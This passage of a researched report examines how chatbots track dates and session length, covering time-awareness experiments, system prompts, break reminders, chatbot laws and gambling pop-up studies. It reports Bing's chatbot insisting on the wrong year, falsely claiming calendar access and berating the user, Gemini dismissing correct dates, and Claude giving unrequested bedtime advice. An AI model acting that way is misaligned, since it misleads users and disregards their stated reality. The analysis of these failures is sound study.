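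The researchers describe this as "temporal empathy", but the models did not need any sense of time to do it. They may have learned that people who want a quick answer want a short one. The result shows that a model will adapt to what a user says about time without a clock to confirm it. This is helpful when the user is in a hurry, but it could be harmful if a manic user says there is no time to sleep.

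The third experiment was a game in which the model had to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it exploded. Every 500 tokens of thinking used about five seconds, and the model saw the remaining seconds before each move. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less as the time ran down, while Qwen-2.5-72B wrote little from the start and hardly changed. Because the game supplied the countdown, it tested whether models act on a clock, not whether they can track time without one. Wang and colleagues tested six models, none of them commercial, and newer versions have replaced them all.

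### Keeping to a deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether a model keeps track of time when it is told the deadline only once. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer and had four, five or six minutes to agree on terms such as salary, holidays and start date. To imitate speech, each message used up time at 150 words a minute, so a 93-word message took about 37 seconds. The models were given this rule and could have used it to work out most of the elapsed time.

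In one condition, the models were told only the total time, at the start. In the other, they also saw the remaining time at every turn, in a note such as "137 seconds left". GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations in the first condition and 32% in the second. The offers were about equally good in both, but the models accepted them far more often when they could see the remaining time.

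When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so poor negotiating skills do not explain its failures under the time limit. It could act on a limit expressed in messages, but it did not convert words into seconds without help.

Results for other models were mixed. Updates raised GPT-4.1's rate from 45% to 72%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so its results are weak evidence about its sense of time. Only five of the ten models and settings compared showed a statistically significant benefit. The study also had no human comparison group, and people who hear a deadline only once may lose track of it too.

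#### Reminders, urgency and self-tracking

A countdown could help because it gives the model the time left, or just because it reminds the model that there is a deadline. To test which, Sehgal and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, without giving any number. This produced more deals than the countdown did. A prompt to change its behaviour seemed to help the model more than the exact time did.

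In May 2026, the researchers ran two further tests on three models. In one, they repeated the original time limit at every turn. In the other, they told the models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table below shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal in each test and in comparison runs from the same month.

| Model | Added help | Limit stated once | With added help | Remaining time shown |
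|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little. Telling the model to track time helped GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did, but did not help GPT-5-mini. OpenAI has since released newer models, and because these three differed, a method that works for one may not work for its successor.

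The countdown result favours giving an assistant the session length instead of expecting it to keep count. But the urgency result shows that the number alone may not be enough. An assistant could see "session length: 19 hours" and still give the driving route unless its instructions or training also lead it to ask about sleep when a session runs long.

### Estimating its own running time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared four models' predictions of how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, with the actual times. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was almost four times. Estimates from two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were usually too short and had no significant relation to the actual times.

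The large models seemed to base their predictions on how long such tasks take people. They predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work that they finished in a few seconds. Garikaparthi also chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, which is worse than guessing, though 11 pairs is a very small sample.

Models' estimates of how long a task took were not much better when they had just done it. On average, GPT-4o estimated that it had spent 42 seconds on replies that took eight. In longer tasks, where the model ran programs and edited files, it reported "30 seconds" for work that had lasted ten minutes. A model cannot observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is. Generating the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer.

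These models are no longer the newest, and agents that run programs today often have timestamps in their logs that they could check. But in an ordinary chat without timestamps, a user who asks "how long have we been talking?" will get a guess. Someone who has already lost track of the time may believe that guess if it sounds precise.

### Interpreting what people say about time

An assistant also has to interpret remarks such as "the evening flew by". *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) compares how 60 people and 14 models judge how time feels. In one story, Emily spends an evening at home either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. The evenings are equally long, and the question is which felt longer to her. In stories like this, people judged that the empty evening felt longer 70% of the time, and the models did so 84% of the time.

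The researchers tested five such effects of context on felt time. Wherever people showed an effect, the models showed it in the same direction but usually more strongly. On average, the models chose the answer psychologists would predict more often than people did, by 17 percentage points. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than most models in the other tests, though both models' developers have since released stronger ones.

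A model may therefore read too much into a passage-of-time judgement. If a user says that the night flew by, the model might infer that they were busy and happy and have underestimated the hours, which could easily be wrong for an individual user.

### When the user contradicts the timestamp

None of the tests described here measures whether a model keeps to a timestamp when a distressed user contradicts it. The closest are the two in which clues conflict. The misleading clue is a paragraph about another year in *EvolveBench* and the length of a reply in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Unlike these clues, a user can repeat that it has only been an hour, get upset or accuse the assistant of lying, and a model that followed the clock at first might then give way.

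A model could also fail in the example without the user arguing. The user mentions "an hour or two" in passing and asks for a route. The model might not compare that estimate with the timestamps, just as the Qwen3 models rarely mentioned the time in TicToc. Or it might work out that nineteen hours have passed and still congratulate the user on a productive couple of hours, because agreeing seems more polite. Both failures would produce the same reply, so scoring only the reply could not distinguish them.

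A model that always trusted its own date over the user's would also be unsafe, because chatbots have publicly insisted on the wrong year to users who had it right. When a user disputes the time, the assistant has to consider whether its date comes from a current timestamp or only from its training data, and whether the time zone is correct.

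## What deployed assistants have done about dates, long sessions and sleep

In two public disputes about what year it was, the user was right and the chatbot insisted on an earlier year. The first chatbot had the correct date but abandoned it, and the second apparently did not have the current date. Companies have since published some of what they tell their models about time, and two have added break reminders. One assistant has also told users to go to bed without reliable access to the time.

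### Chatbots that insisted on the wrong year

In February 2023, a Reddit user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces much of the conversation. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user asked for today's date, it correctly answered 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that December 2022 was in the past, the chatbot changed the year instead of correcting its claim about the film. It said that the date was 12 February 2022 and that the user would have to wait about ten months.

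The user checked their phone, which showed 2023. The chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus or the wrong settings, and claimed to have access to the calendar and the time. It called the user unreasonable and told them to admit their mistake, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

The evidence for this exchange is a set of screenshots, which Willison thought were probably genuine because other users had posted similar ones. When Pringle showed the replies to Microsoft for *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (2023), a spokesperson did not dispute them and said the company expected mistakes during a preview. Microsoft then limited how people could use the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*.

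The chatbot already had the date, so supplying it would not have prevented this. A leaked document that seems to contain its instructions gives 2021 as the end of its built-in knowledge, which may be why it treated a film from December 2022 as unreleased. Once it had told the user that the film was not out yet, it could stay consistent only by changing the year. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested had a milder form of this problem. They could repeat the date they were given while using verb tenses that fit a different one.

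The second dispute involved Google's Gemini 3. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, tried the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. This time, access to current information settled the dispute. The model apologised and wrote that it had "a massive case of temporal shock", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

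A model can also reject a date without arguing. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user on Google's developer forum describes asking for help with a script. The model's reasoning attributed the 2025 dates in the user's material to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, but then described 3 April 2025 as "about a year from now". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports a similar case during the editing of a newsletter about recent events, where the model's reasoning treated the text as fiction set in 2025.

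Both users found the mistake only because the product showed them some of the model's reasoning. A model that dismissed message timestamps in the same way could ignore a sixteen-hour session without anyone noticing. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the model where the timestamps come from, as *Before You Continue* does in its system prompt.

All of these users were sure of the year. Someone who had been awake for three nights and no longer knew the date might have believed the chatbot, or stayed up longer arguing with it.

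### What current products tell their models

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the Claude apps' system prompt of 9 November 2026, which has one slot for the time, near the end. The slot's name suggests that it holds both a date and an hour, but the page does not show what the software inserts or which time zone it uses.

In April, Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) described the current date as information that Claude receives "at the start of every conversation", so that date may be wrong by the end of a long night. The November prompt does not mention message timestamps, session length or a clock tool.

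Some conversations may include more than this. Anthropic's current index page, *System prompts*, says the company publishes only one version of each current prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison also asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, and it described further instructions that the apps add for features such as memory. Developers who build their own products on Claude do not get the apps' prompt, so they have to supply the date themselves.

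The date's position in the system prompt affects cost. In an older edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the date in its opening lines. Newer prompts put it near the end, which Willison notes makes sense for caching. When many requests begin with exactly the same text, a company's servers can process that text once and reuse the result. A date near the top makes requests differ almost from the start, so the servers can reuse very little.

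Caching also gives operators a reason not to update the date in the system prompt during a conversation, because the servers would have to reprocess everything after the date. A timestamp on each new message leaves the earlier text unchanged, so reprocessing is a weak reason to leave timestamps out.

In its prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone on the current date. If a user mentions a later event that Claude can't look up, it should neither confirm nor deny it. Under that rule, the Bing chatbot would have replied that it could not tell whether the film was out, and the argument might never have started. But the rule covers news and doesn't help Claude work out how long a user has been writing.

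For ChatGPT, the evidence comes from requests on OpenAI's forum. The user cunicorn writes in *Add Time Awareness to Long-Term Conversations* that the model has "order memory" but no "time memory", so it can track the order of messages but may treat photos from several days ago as part of today. In *Feature Request*, Gryow asks for timestamps visible to both the user and the model, and points out that "I can't sleep" means something different at 3:30 a.m. than at 3:30 p.m. Gryow suggests making the timestamps optional to protect privacy.

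Forum staff promised to pass on both requests, and one staff member said they could not share a timeline. Neither page shows when the user posted. Gryow's example is set on Friday 26 June, which matches the 2026 calendar, so some users apparently still lacked timestamps that summer. But both users were judging from the model's replies, and OpenAI may have changed what it supplies since then.

### Claude's advice to go to bed

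In spring 2026, many people complained that Claude kept telling them to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, some months old. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that at about 8:30 a.m. it often told them to get some rest and continue "in the morning". Some users found the advice thoughtful, while others found it annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong.

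Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "Bit of a character tic" in a post on X, and wrote that the company hoped to fix it in future models. He did not explain the cause. Users and outside experts have suggested several:

- Anthropic may have added the advice to protect users' wellbeing.
- Anthropic may have wanted to save computing power by shortening conversations.
- A hidden system prompt may have encouraged it. This was one suggestion from Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research company.
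- Claude may have been repeating what people write in similar situations. Jan Liphardt, a professor of bioengineering at Stanford, pointed to the many books in its training data that mention people's need for sleep.
- Claude may have been trying to wrap up because the conversation had almost filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Derikiants suggested this too.

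Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks the first two are unlikely because Claude does not receive information about a person's usage. McAllister's comment is also evidence against them, since a company would not usually describe a deliberate feature as a tic it hoped to fix.

The published prompts make the third possibility less likely. The wellbeing instructions in the April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest public model at the time, do not mention sleep. Neither do those in the January prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). An unpublished prompt could still have mentioned sleep. Both published prompts also ask Claude to care for users' "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", and a model might turn that general instruction into advice about bedtime.

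Either of the remaining two explanations could account for a "good night" at 8:30 in the morning, because neither requires Claude to have the correct time. A model might also infer from a long conversation that it is late. The models Wang and colleagues tested often estimated duration from the amount of text, even when they had timestamps. Anthropic could investigate by replaying the same conversations with different hours in the prompt, and then with the same hour but less text. Until someone publishes such a test, these explanations are all conjecture.

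At 8:30 a.m., "get some rest" is good advice for someone who has been up all night. The clear mistake was referring to the morning as if it were still to come. At 5:40 a.m., the same advice would suit the user in the example, but only by luck. If they had already heard it several times after a full night's sleep, they would have good reason to ignore it.

It is unclear whether later models have stopped making remarks about sleep. Anthropic's November prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains no instruction to make or avoid them. If they have stopped, the cause must be a change in training or in instructions that Anthropic does not publish.

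### Reminders from the software

When the software shows a break reminder as a fixed message, the model's sense of time does not matter.

OpenAI introduced a reminder to take breaks from ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. The sample pop-up in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is headed "Just checking in" and reads, "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*, users have to click through the pop-up to continue, much as players do with reminders in some Nintendo games.

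OpenAI wrote that the reminder appears in "long sessions", but did not say how long a session has to be or whether the software counts hours or messages. It also planned to keep adjusting when the reminder appears, so a threshold an outsider measured in August 2025 might soon have been out of date.

The announcement contains no results, and later click counts would be hard to interpret. A person might press "This was helpful" because they were about to stop, or just to close the box, and OpenAI can't tell from either button whether they went to bed. OpenAI writes that it judges success by whether people did what they came for, not by time spent. It says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and someone who chats through every night would do well on that measure.

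The wording is also vague, since "a while" could mean 90 minutes or 19 hours. The user in the example, who believes they have been working for an hour or two, could agree that this is a while and press "Keep chatting" without noticing their mistake. A pop-up that read "You started at 10:40 yesterday" would correct it, and the software could fill in the time without involving the model.

#### Limits that users set for themselves

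Anthropic announced a different kind of reminder on 9 July 2026, in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). Users can ask for a reminder after a set amount of use, or set quiet hours. Anthropic describes both as "reminders of your own preferences". They are part of a wider feature that shows people what they use Claude for and when. *Anthropic's Reflection* (Axios, 2026) reports that the feature is available to both free and paid users.

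The feature shows that Anthropic's software already records when people use Claude, whether or not the company passes that record to the model.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains how both settings work. For a break reminder, the user chooses a daily amount of time. When the reminder appears, they can stop, snooze it or dismiss it. For quiet hours, they choose days of the week and a start and end time. If they open Claude during those hours, a message reminds them that they set the time aside, and they can press "Continue".

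Suppose the user in the example had set a daily limit of eight hours. They wrote from 10:40 to 18:00 on Tuesday, which is seven hours and 20 minutes, and started again at 21:00. If the software counts the short pauses between messages, the reminder appears at 21:40. If the count then restarts at midnight, they have used only five hours and 40 minutes of Wednesday's allowance by 05:40, so they get no new reminder during the part of the night when they most need one. A limit on session length would avoid this problem because it would not restart at midnight.

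Quiet hours from 23:00 to 07:00 might not help either. The help page describes a message for people who open Claude during quiet hours, but doesn't mention one for people who opened it earlier and are still typing.

Even so, a limit users set for themselves has an advantage over a remark from the model. Someone with bipolar disorder could choose quiet hours while well, and during an episode the message would remind them of their own decision instead of questioning their state. But they could still press "Continue" or change the setting, and people who have never been ill have little reason to set quiet hours. The Danish man who became manic after weeks of intense ChatGPT use, for example, had no psychiatric history.

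| Reminder | What triggers it | Does it depend on the hour? | Can it respond to what the user says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's pop-up | A long session; OpenAI gives no threshold | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Claude's break reminder | A daily total that the user chose | No | No |
| Claude's quiet hours | Opening Claude at a time the user set aside | Yes | No |
| Claude's own remarks about sleep | Unknown | Unclear; users report that it often gets the hour wrong | Yes |

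A timer can measure a session accurately, but it would treat a rested night-shift nurse and a manic user the same way. If a user mentions that they have not slept, a model can respond to that, but without timestamps it may be wrong about the date and how long the session has lasted. Some governments now require reminders from certain chatbots, and researchers have tested whether reminders change what people do.

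### OpenAI's example of a sleepless driver

Three weeks after announcing the pop-up, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes a user much like the one with the funding application. The user enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive "24/7" because they have gone two nights without sleep and realised they are invincible. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, or might take the message as play, and could subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

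OpenAI wrote that it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would ground the user in reality by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest before any action. It gave no release date and did not explain how it would test the change. It reported that GPT-5 already gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, but that figure applies to the model before the update and does not separate out cases involving lost sleep.

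The promised response would be much better than encouragement. But it recommends only rest and does not mention a doctor, so it is incomplete for someone who may be manic.

This example is easier than the one with the funding application because the user mentions the lost sleep unprompted. A model trained only on messages like OpenAI's might treat a request for a route at 05:40 as ordinary.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards. A model might therefore be least likely to recommend rest late in a long session, when the user may need it most. A pop-up avoids this problem because its wording doesn't depend on the length of the conversation.

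### Anthropic's instructions on mania and users' choices

Claude's published prompts have included a rule about mania since at least January 2026, when it appeared in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Under this rule, if Claude notices signs that someone unknowingly has symptoms such as mania or psychosis, it should avoid reinforcing related beliefs and share its concerns openly. It can also suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trust.

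To follow this rule, Claude has to notice the signs. In the example, the message shows little more than a cheerful person with a meeting to get to. Claude would need a record of time to see that the person had spent the night writing, and the published prompts do not provide one.

The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also affects how Claude could raise the subject. It instructs Claude to avoid claims about a user's mental state and not to name a diagnosis the user has not disclosed. A stated reason is that Claude depends on what users tell it and cannot verify it. This is true of mood and sleep, but not of session length if the software supplies timestamps. Claude could then tell the user when the session started without commenting on their mental state.

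Another rule in the same prompt might discourage this. When Claude raises a concern about mental health, it should avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". Anthropic may have wanted to prevent long lists of a distressed person's earlier statements, but a cautious model could also take the rule to mean that it shouldn't mention when the session started. An explicit exception for times and dates would prevent that reading.

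The November prompt for Claude Opus 5 also tells Claude not to ask "safety assessment questions" if it suspects a mental health crisis, and to express its concerns directly instead. A model could wrongly avoid asking a driver whether they have slept, which is an ordinary precaution, because doctors also ask about sleep when they suspect mania. The wellbeing section of the Fable 5.1 prompt lacks this rule, so two Claude models could handle the same request differently.

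#### Respect for what the user decides

Several rules favour doing what the user asks. Under the November prompt, Claude should treat the person as a capable adult and respect their ability to make informed decisions, unless it suspects they are a minor. Reasonable disagreements do not count as a loss of contact with reality, which would protect a user who correctly insisted on the year. Claude should put a person's wellbeing ahead of the task when they are in crisis or express distress, but the user who wants a route expresses no distress.

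OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its August 2025 announcement described its aim as "guiding—not deciding" when people face personal challenges. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer. But OpenAI promised a direct recommendation for the sleepless driver. The difference is reasonable because tired driving can kill other people and is dangerous whatever the driver's values.

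Anthropic's rules about asking questions also affect how Claude handles the request for a route. In the April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told the model that people usually want a reasonable attempt straight away, and that it should ask first only when it cannot answer without the missing information. Claude can give a route without knowing whether the driver has slept, so it would probably have done so. In the November prompt, which is more flexible, Anthropic tells Claude to try to address the request before asking for clarification, and to ask at most one question in each reply.

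Under the November prompt, Claude could give the route and ask in the same message whether the user has slept. But the user would already have the directions and could leave without replying.

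## Reminders of elapsed time in law and in trials

OpenAI and Anthropic added break reminders voluntarily, but California, New York and China now require some chatbots to interrupt long conversations. These laws mostly cover chatbots that people use for companionship, and some of the required notices disclose that the chatbot is an AI, not how long the user has been talking. Nobody seems to have published a trial of time reminders in a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from studies of gambling sites, social media, hospital wards and people trying to fall asleep.

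### California's reminder for minors

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. It covers chatbots that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

An operator that knows a user is a minor must show them a notice at least every three hours while they continue chatting, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The notice does not have to give the time or the session length, so a 15-year-old who has lost track of time could be told to take a break without being told that it is 03:00. A teenager who gave a false date of birth might see no notice, because the duty applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor.

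Adults get no regular notice. An operator must tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required operators to give every user a notice at the start and every three hours, but that notice was also about the chatbot being artificial.

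It is less clear whether the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The law excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. People also use general assistants for companionship, so an operator could not safely rely on the exclusion.

### California's limits on children's sessions

On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes beyond reminders by requiring companion chatbots, from 1 July 2027, to limit users under 18 by default to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits.

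Operators must also give children "usage reminders", but the law sets no interval or wording for them. A separate notice that the chatbot is an AI system must reappear periodically during long conversations. Operators must take reasonable measures to ensure the chatbot doesn't discourage a child from taking breaks.

A limit works even if the user ignores reminders or disbelieves the clock. The 13-year-old girl whose case Aquilina reported spent five hours a night with a chatbot, and a two-hour limit would have cut that sharply. But the law does not define a day, so the count could restart at midnight, as Claude's daily limit might, and allow four hours in one night. The law also does not specify how long a pause must last before a new session begins. If five minutes is enough, the one-hour limit requires only a short break.

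The limits could also apply to adults. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and may change the default limits only for users it actually knows are not children. An adult working through the night could lose access after an hour, even if well rested. Most operators will probably prefer to check ages.

SB 1119 also deletes the three-hour reminder in SB 243 and sets no later start date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so from January to June 2027 the state may require neither the old reminder nor the new limits.

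The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes laws that set time limits. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parents should have tools to set limits themselves, since what harms one child may be valuable to another. SB 1119 partly meets this objection by letting parents change the defaults. But parents must first link their account to the child's, and children whose parents don't will keep the one-hour limit.

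### New York's reminder that the chatbot is not human

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to give a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours as the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it need not mention time or breaks.

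The governor's office nevertheless listed this duty under the heading "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores, who supports the rule, says the interruption is meant to stop people from developing feelings for the chatbot. A user could work out from the repeated messages that hours have passed, but only if they know the interval and have kept count.

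The full text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) in AGORA defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Operators that break the rule face penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

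Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that such notices help. Their opinion paper of February 2026, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, argues that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation gain little from hearing that it is a machine, and that isolated people might feel worse. The researchers ran no trial, and their objection applies less to a reminder of the time, which does not belittle the relationship. But their call for research on wording, which Michigan State University (2026) also reports, applies to both kinds of reminder.

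### China's reminder of time spent

China's rules come closest to requiring a reminder of elapsed time for adults. Five government departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service, question answering, education and research tools, unless these involve such interaction.

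After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to pay attention to the time they have spent. The reminder can be a pop-up or part of the dialogue, so the model could deliver it. The draft instead required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours, according to Mayer Brown's (2026) summary. The final rule lets the user decide whether to take a break, although it does not clearly require the provider to state the number of hours.

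Lawyers disagree about who must receive the reminder. The summary table in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties that apply when a user shows signs of dependence or addiction. In City-Yuwa's translation, that condition applies only to the reminder that the content comes from AI, and the two-hour rule is in a separate sentence without it. Someone in the first days of mania may use a chatbot all night without any history of heavy use, and under Latham & Watkins' reading they would get no reminder.

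The rules separately require a service to promptly produce calming content and encourage a user to seek help if the provider finds that the user is having extreme mood swings. Even when a breach has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company.

| Law | Who is covered | Interval or limit | Required content | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
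| California, SB 243 | Known minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | Under-18s, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | One hour a session, two hours a day | Usage reminders, with no set wording | 1 July 2027 |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | At the start and at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human | 5 November 2025 |
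| China, interim measures | All users, or only those showing dependence | Every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to time spent | 15 July 2026 |

If the user with the funding application had been writing to a chatbot covered by all of these laws, and the evening silence had restarted the count, they would have received seven reminders under the Chinese rule by 05:40 on Wednesday, the last at 05:00. Under New York's rule, they would have received an opening notice and four more, at 13:40, 16:40, midnight and 03:00, all stating that the chatbot was not human. California's law would have required no regular notice because the user was known to be an adult. None of these laws would have required the chatbot to tell the user that they had started at 10:40 the previous morning.

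They would probably have received no reminders, because help with an application counts as work, and both New York and China exclude work tools. Several of the patients in the case reports also began with practical tasks. The rules depend on the type of product and the length of the session, not on the time of day.

More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states this year.

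### Pop-ups on gambling sites

Gamblers can lose track of time as they play, and gambling companies have used pop-up messages for years. Gambling is the best-measured comparison for time reminders from AI assistants because researchers can see exactly when each player stopped.

In 2014, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied an online slot-machine site that had introduced a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. It showed players how many games they had played and let them choose whether to continue. The researchers compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after. Only a few thousand players reached 1,000 games. Five of them stopped at exactly that point before the pop-up was introduced, and 45 did afterwards.

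A year later, *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined a fuller message on the same kind of site. The new message also included statements that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that a break often helps. The study compared a sample of 800,000 sessions from the three months before the new message with another 800,000 from the three months after.

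| Message at 1,000 games | Sessions that reached it | Sessions that ended there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
| Fuller | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

The paper gives the second share as 1.39%, which does not match its own counts. The fuller message doubled the rate, but that is only about one extra stop in every 130 long sessions. The fuller message also added several statements at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of them helped. Players were not assigned to messages at random, and many probably saw both.

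The results show little about whether the time surprised people, because both messages gave a number of games. To work out the time, players had to know that 1,000 games take about an hour. The measure also counts someone who finished ten minutes after the pop-up as having ignored it, so the true effect may be larger. However, of the 71 players who stopped at the plain message, 59 played on past it in another session.

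In the example, a reminder that stopped 1.42% of users each time would have little effect. Even if all seven reminders under the Chinese rule worked equally well and independently, fewer than one user in ten would have stopped by 05:40. The actual share would probably be lower, since people learn to dismiss repeated reminders.

#### Asking, and holding people to their own limits

Auer and Griffiths cite laboratory experiments on gambling in which messages that made players reflect, such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?", influenced thoughts and behaviour more than plain information did. An assistant could prompt similar reflection by asking a user when they think they started and then giving the recorded time. Comparing the two times would also reveal a large error in the user's sense of time, which a plain reminder cannot do.

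The best time for a message is uncertain. One study that Auer and Griffiths summarise found a pop-up after 60 minutes more effective than one after 15, 30 or 45. Another compared 30 with 60 minutes and found no difference in whether people read the message or stopped. These findings don't help in choosing between a reminder after two hours and one after ten.

Messages have worked much better when they reminded people of a limit they had set themselves. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a randomised experiment by Stewart and Wohl in which 59 students played a virtual slot machine with a spending limit they had set. Of those who got a reminder on reaching the limit, 90% kept to it, compared with 43% of those who got none. Students who became more detached from their surroundings while playing were less likely to keep to it. However,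 the limit was on money rather than time, and students in a laboratory have less reason to continue than gamblers at home.

A gambler absorbed in a game resembles a user absorbed in a project, and both can dismiss a pop-up with one click. But for many chatbot users, stopping is the wrong measure of a reminder's success. If the user in the example read that they had been writing since the previous morning and took the train instead of driving, the reminder would have prevented the main danger even if they kept working.

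### Time limits on social media

In 2023, TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers. Once they reached it, they had to enter a passcode to continue. In TikTok's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents that NPR reported on in October 2024. The prompt arrived on time and stated a real limit, but teenagers had not chosen that limit and could easily get past it.

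Limits that people choose have done better here too. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. One group could set daily limits for individual apps on their phones. Over 12 weeks, that group used the studied apps, mainly social media, for 22 minutes less a day than the others, or about 16% less. The participants had volunteered for a study of screen time and many wanted to cut down, but a manic user in the middle of a project may not want to.

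An average fall of 22 minutes a day also doesn't show whether anyone who would have stayed up all night went to bed instead, which is what matters here. The fall could come from many people scrolling a little less in the evening.

### Warnings inside a chatbot

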